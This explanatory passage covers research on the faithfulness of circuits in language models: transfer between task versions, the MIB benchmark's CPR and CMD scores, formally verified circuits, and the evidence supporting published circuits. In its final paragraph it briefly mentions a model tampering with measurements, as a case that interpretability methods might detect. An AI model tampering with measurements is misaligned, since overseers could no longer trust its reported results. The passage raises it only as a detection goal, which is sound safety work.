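In one of the four tasks, the prompt lists several objects and the box each one is in, and the model must name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The table shows the results for all pairs of task versions. A circuit found on one version counts as transferring to another if it scores about as well there as that version's own circuit does.

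| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total mostly reflects the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Transfer in only one direction also does not prove that the model uses two separate mechanisms, because the harder version may need everything the easier one needs and more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the reverse. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms, though even these circuits shared about 62% of their connections, judging by their median overlap.

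Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit can combine two unrelated tasks. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. They then ran one search on an equal mix of both kinds of prompts and found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. The separate circuits scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks. About 15% of the combined circuit's connections came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both.

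This is less surprising given that each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections, roughly 50,000 in Llama, which left room for more than one mechanism. But the result still shows that a researcher who gets one faithful circuit from a set of prompts can't conclude that the model processes them all in the same way.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group prompts by which connections have high scores, then search for a circuit in each group. The grouping always separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the groups largely matched the two versions, and in four of those pairs different circuits clearly covered different versions. Random grouping produced a clear division like this for two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

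### A shared benchmark

Because studies use different prompts and metrics, their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed corrupted prompts and a private test set. It covers four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 small is at most 9% accurate on the last three tasks, so it is of little use for studying how models do them.

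One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It scores circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and plots faithfulness against size. Two numbers summarise the curve:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under the curve. Higher is better, so this measure rewards finding components that help with the task.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD):** the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best, so this measure also requires components that work against the task.

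Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 for all circuits with fewer than half of the model's connections and 1.5 for all larger ones. The CPR is then 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size. The CMD is 0.5 rather than 0, which shows the mismatch.

By these definitions, circuits with more than half of the model's connections account for half of each score, while circuits with less than 5% of them account for only about a twentieth. Being good at finding the small circuits researchers hope to understand may therefore raise a method's score only slightly. The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit for indirect objects, so researchers can directly check the connections a method selects.

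The best results came from attribution methods, such as attribution patching, and from methods that learn which connections to ablate. The benchmark's other track compares methods for locating a single variable inside an activation, such as the position of a name. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best there, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the activation's ordinary dimensions. The DAS result is relevant to the dispute between Makelov and Wu and their colleagues because it shows that the method finds effective directions, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses them.

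### Circuits with proofs

All of these tests use a sample of inputs, so a circuit could still fail on an input that nobody tried. Hadad and colleagues search for circuits with a mathematical guarantee:

1. Join the full network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. In the copy, fix all components outside the circuit at zero.
2. Use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs, to check whether any input within a small distance of the chosen ones could make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.
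3. If no such input exists, remove another component from the circuit and repeat the check. Otherwise put the last component back and try a different one.

They tested this on small image-recognition networks. The components were neurons for one dataset and image filters for the other three. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary search that checked only sampled images.

| Dataset | Components, ordinary search | Components, proved circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold for all nearby images |
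|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The proved circuits hold for all nearby images by construction and are only slightly larger than those found by the ordinary search. But finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second.

A second guarantee covers the replacement activations, which Miller and colleagues found to matter greatly. It requires the circuit to stay close to the model for every activation that the ablated components could take on inputs in a given range. Only 33 to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement. Hadad and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a circuit with both guarantees stays faithful when other components are added back. Under those conditions, removing components one at a time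 leaves no unnecessary group of components, unlike in the example where components 2 and 3 cancel.

Current verifiers cannot handle the leading models. The guarantee would also be harder to use for text, because a small change to a word's embedding usually does not produce the embedding of another word. A proof that a circuit works for all nearby embeddings would therefore be weak evidence that it works on a new sentence.

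### What supports the published circuits

The published circuits are still far better than random ones. Shi and colleagues found that the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful even than random circuits containing 90%. This is a fairly weak test, because a random circuit can fail by missing a single essential connection, but it rules out the possibility that any large enough part of the model would work as well.

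Agreement between methods also supports a circuit, though the methods are not always independent. On the indirect object task, ACDC selected only heads that path patching had also found, but both methods replace activations with ones from corrupted prompts, so they could share errors. More independent evidence comes from the name movers' weights and from the model's errors on prompts that repeat both names, because neither depends on replacing activations.

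This evidence supports the roles of particular heads better than it supports the exact list of 26. The evidence for the induction circuit as a whole is stronger. That circuit passed two of Shi and colleagues' three tests, and Rai and colleagues found that all nine pairs of circuits for repeated sequences transferred in both directions.

Researchers can still use a circuit that works only on a narrow set of prompts to answer a specific question, such as how GPT-2 small chooses between two names when it is about to output one. They can also use it to find new prompts on which the model should fail, and as a well-studied case for testing new methods. It is much less useful for predicting how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

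Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, came to see its main contribution as showing how incomplete existing explanations were. According to Shlegeris, this led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris does not expect faithful explanations of realistic models and recommends judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements. Another researcher replied that causal scrubbing had confirmed explanations of several small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.
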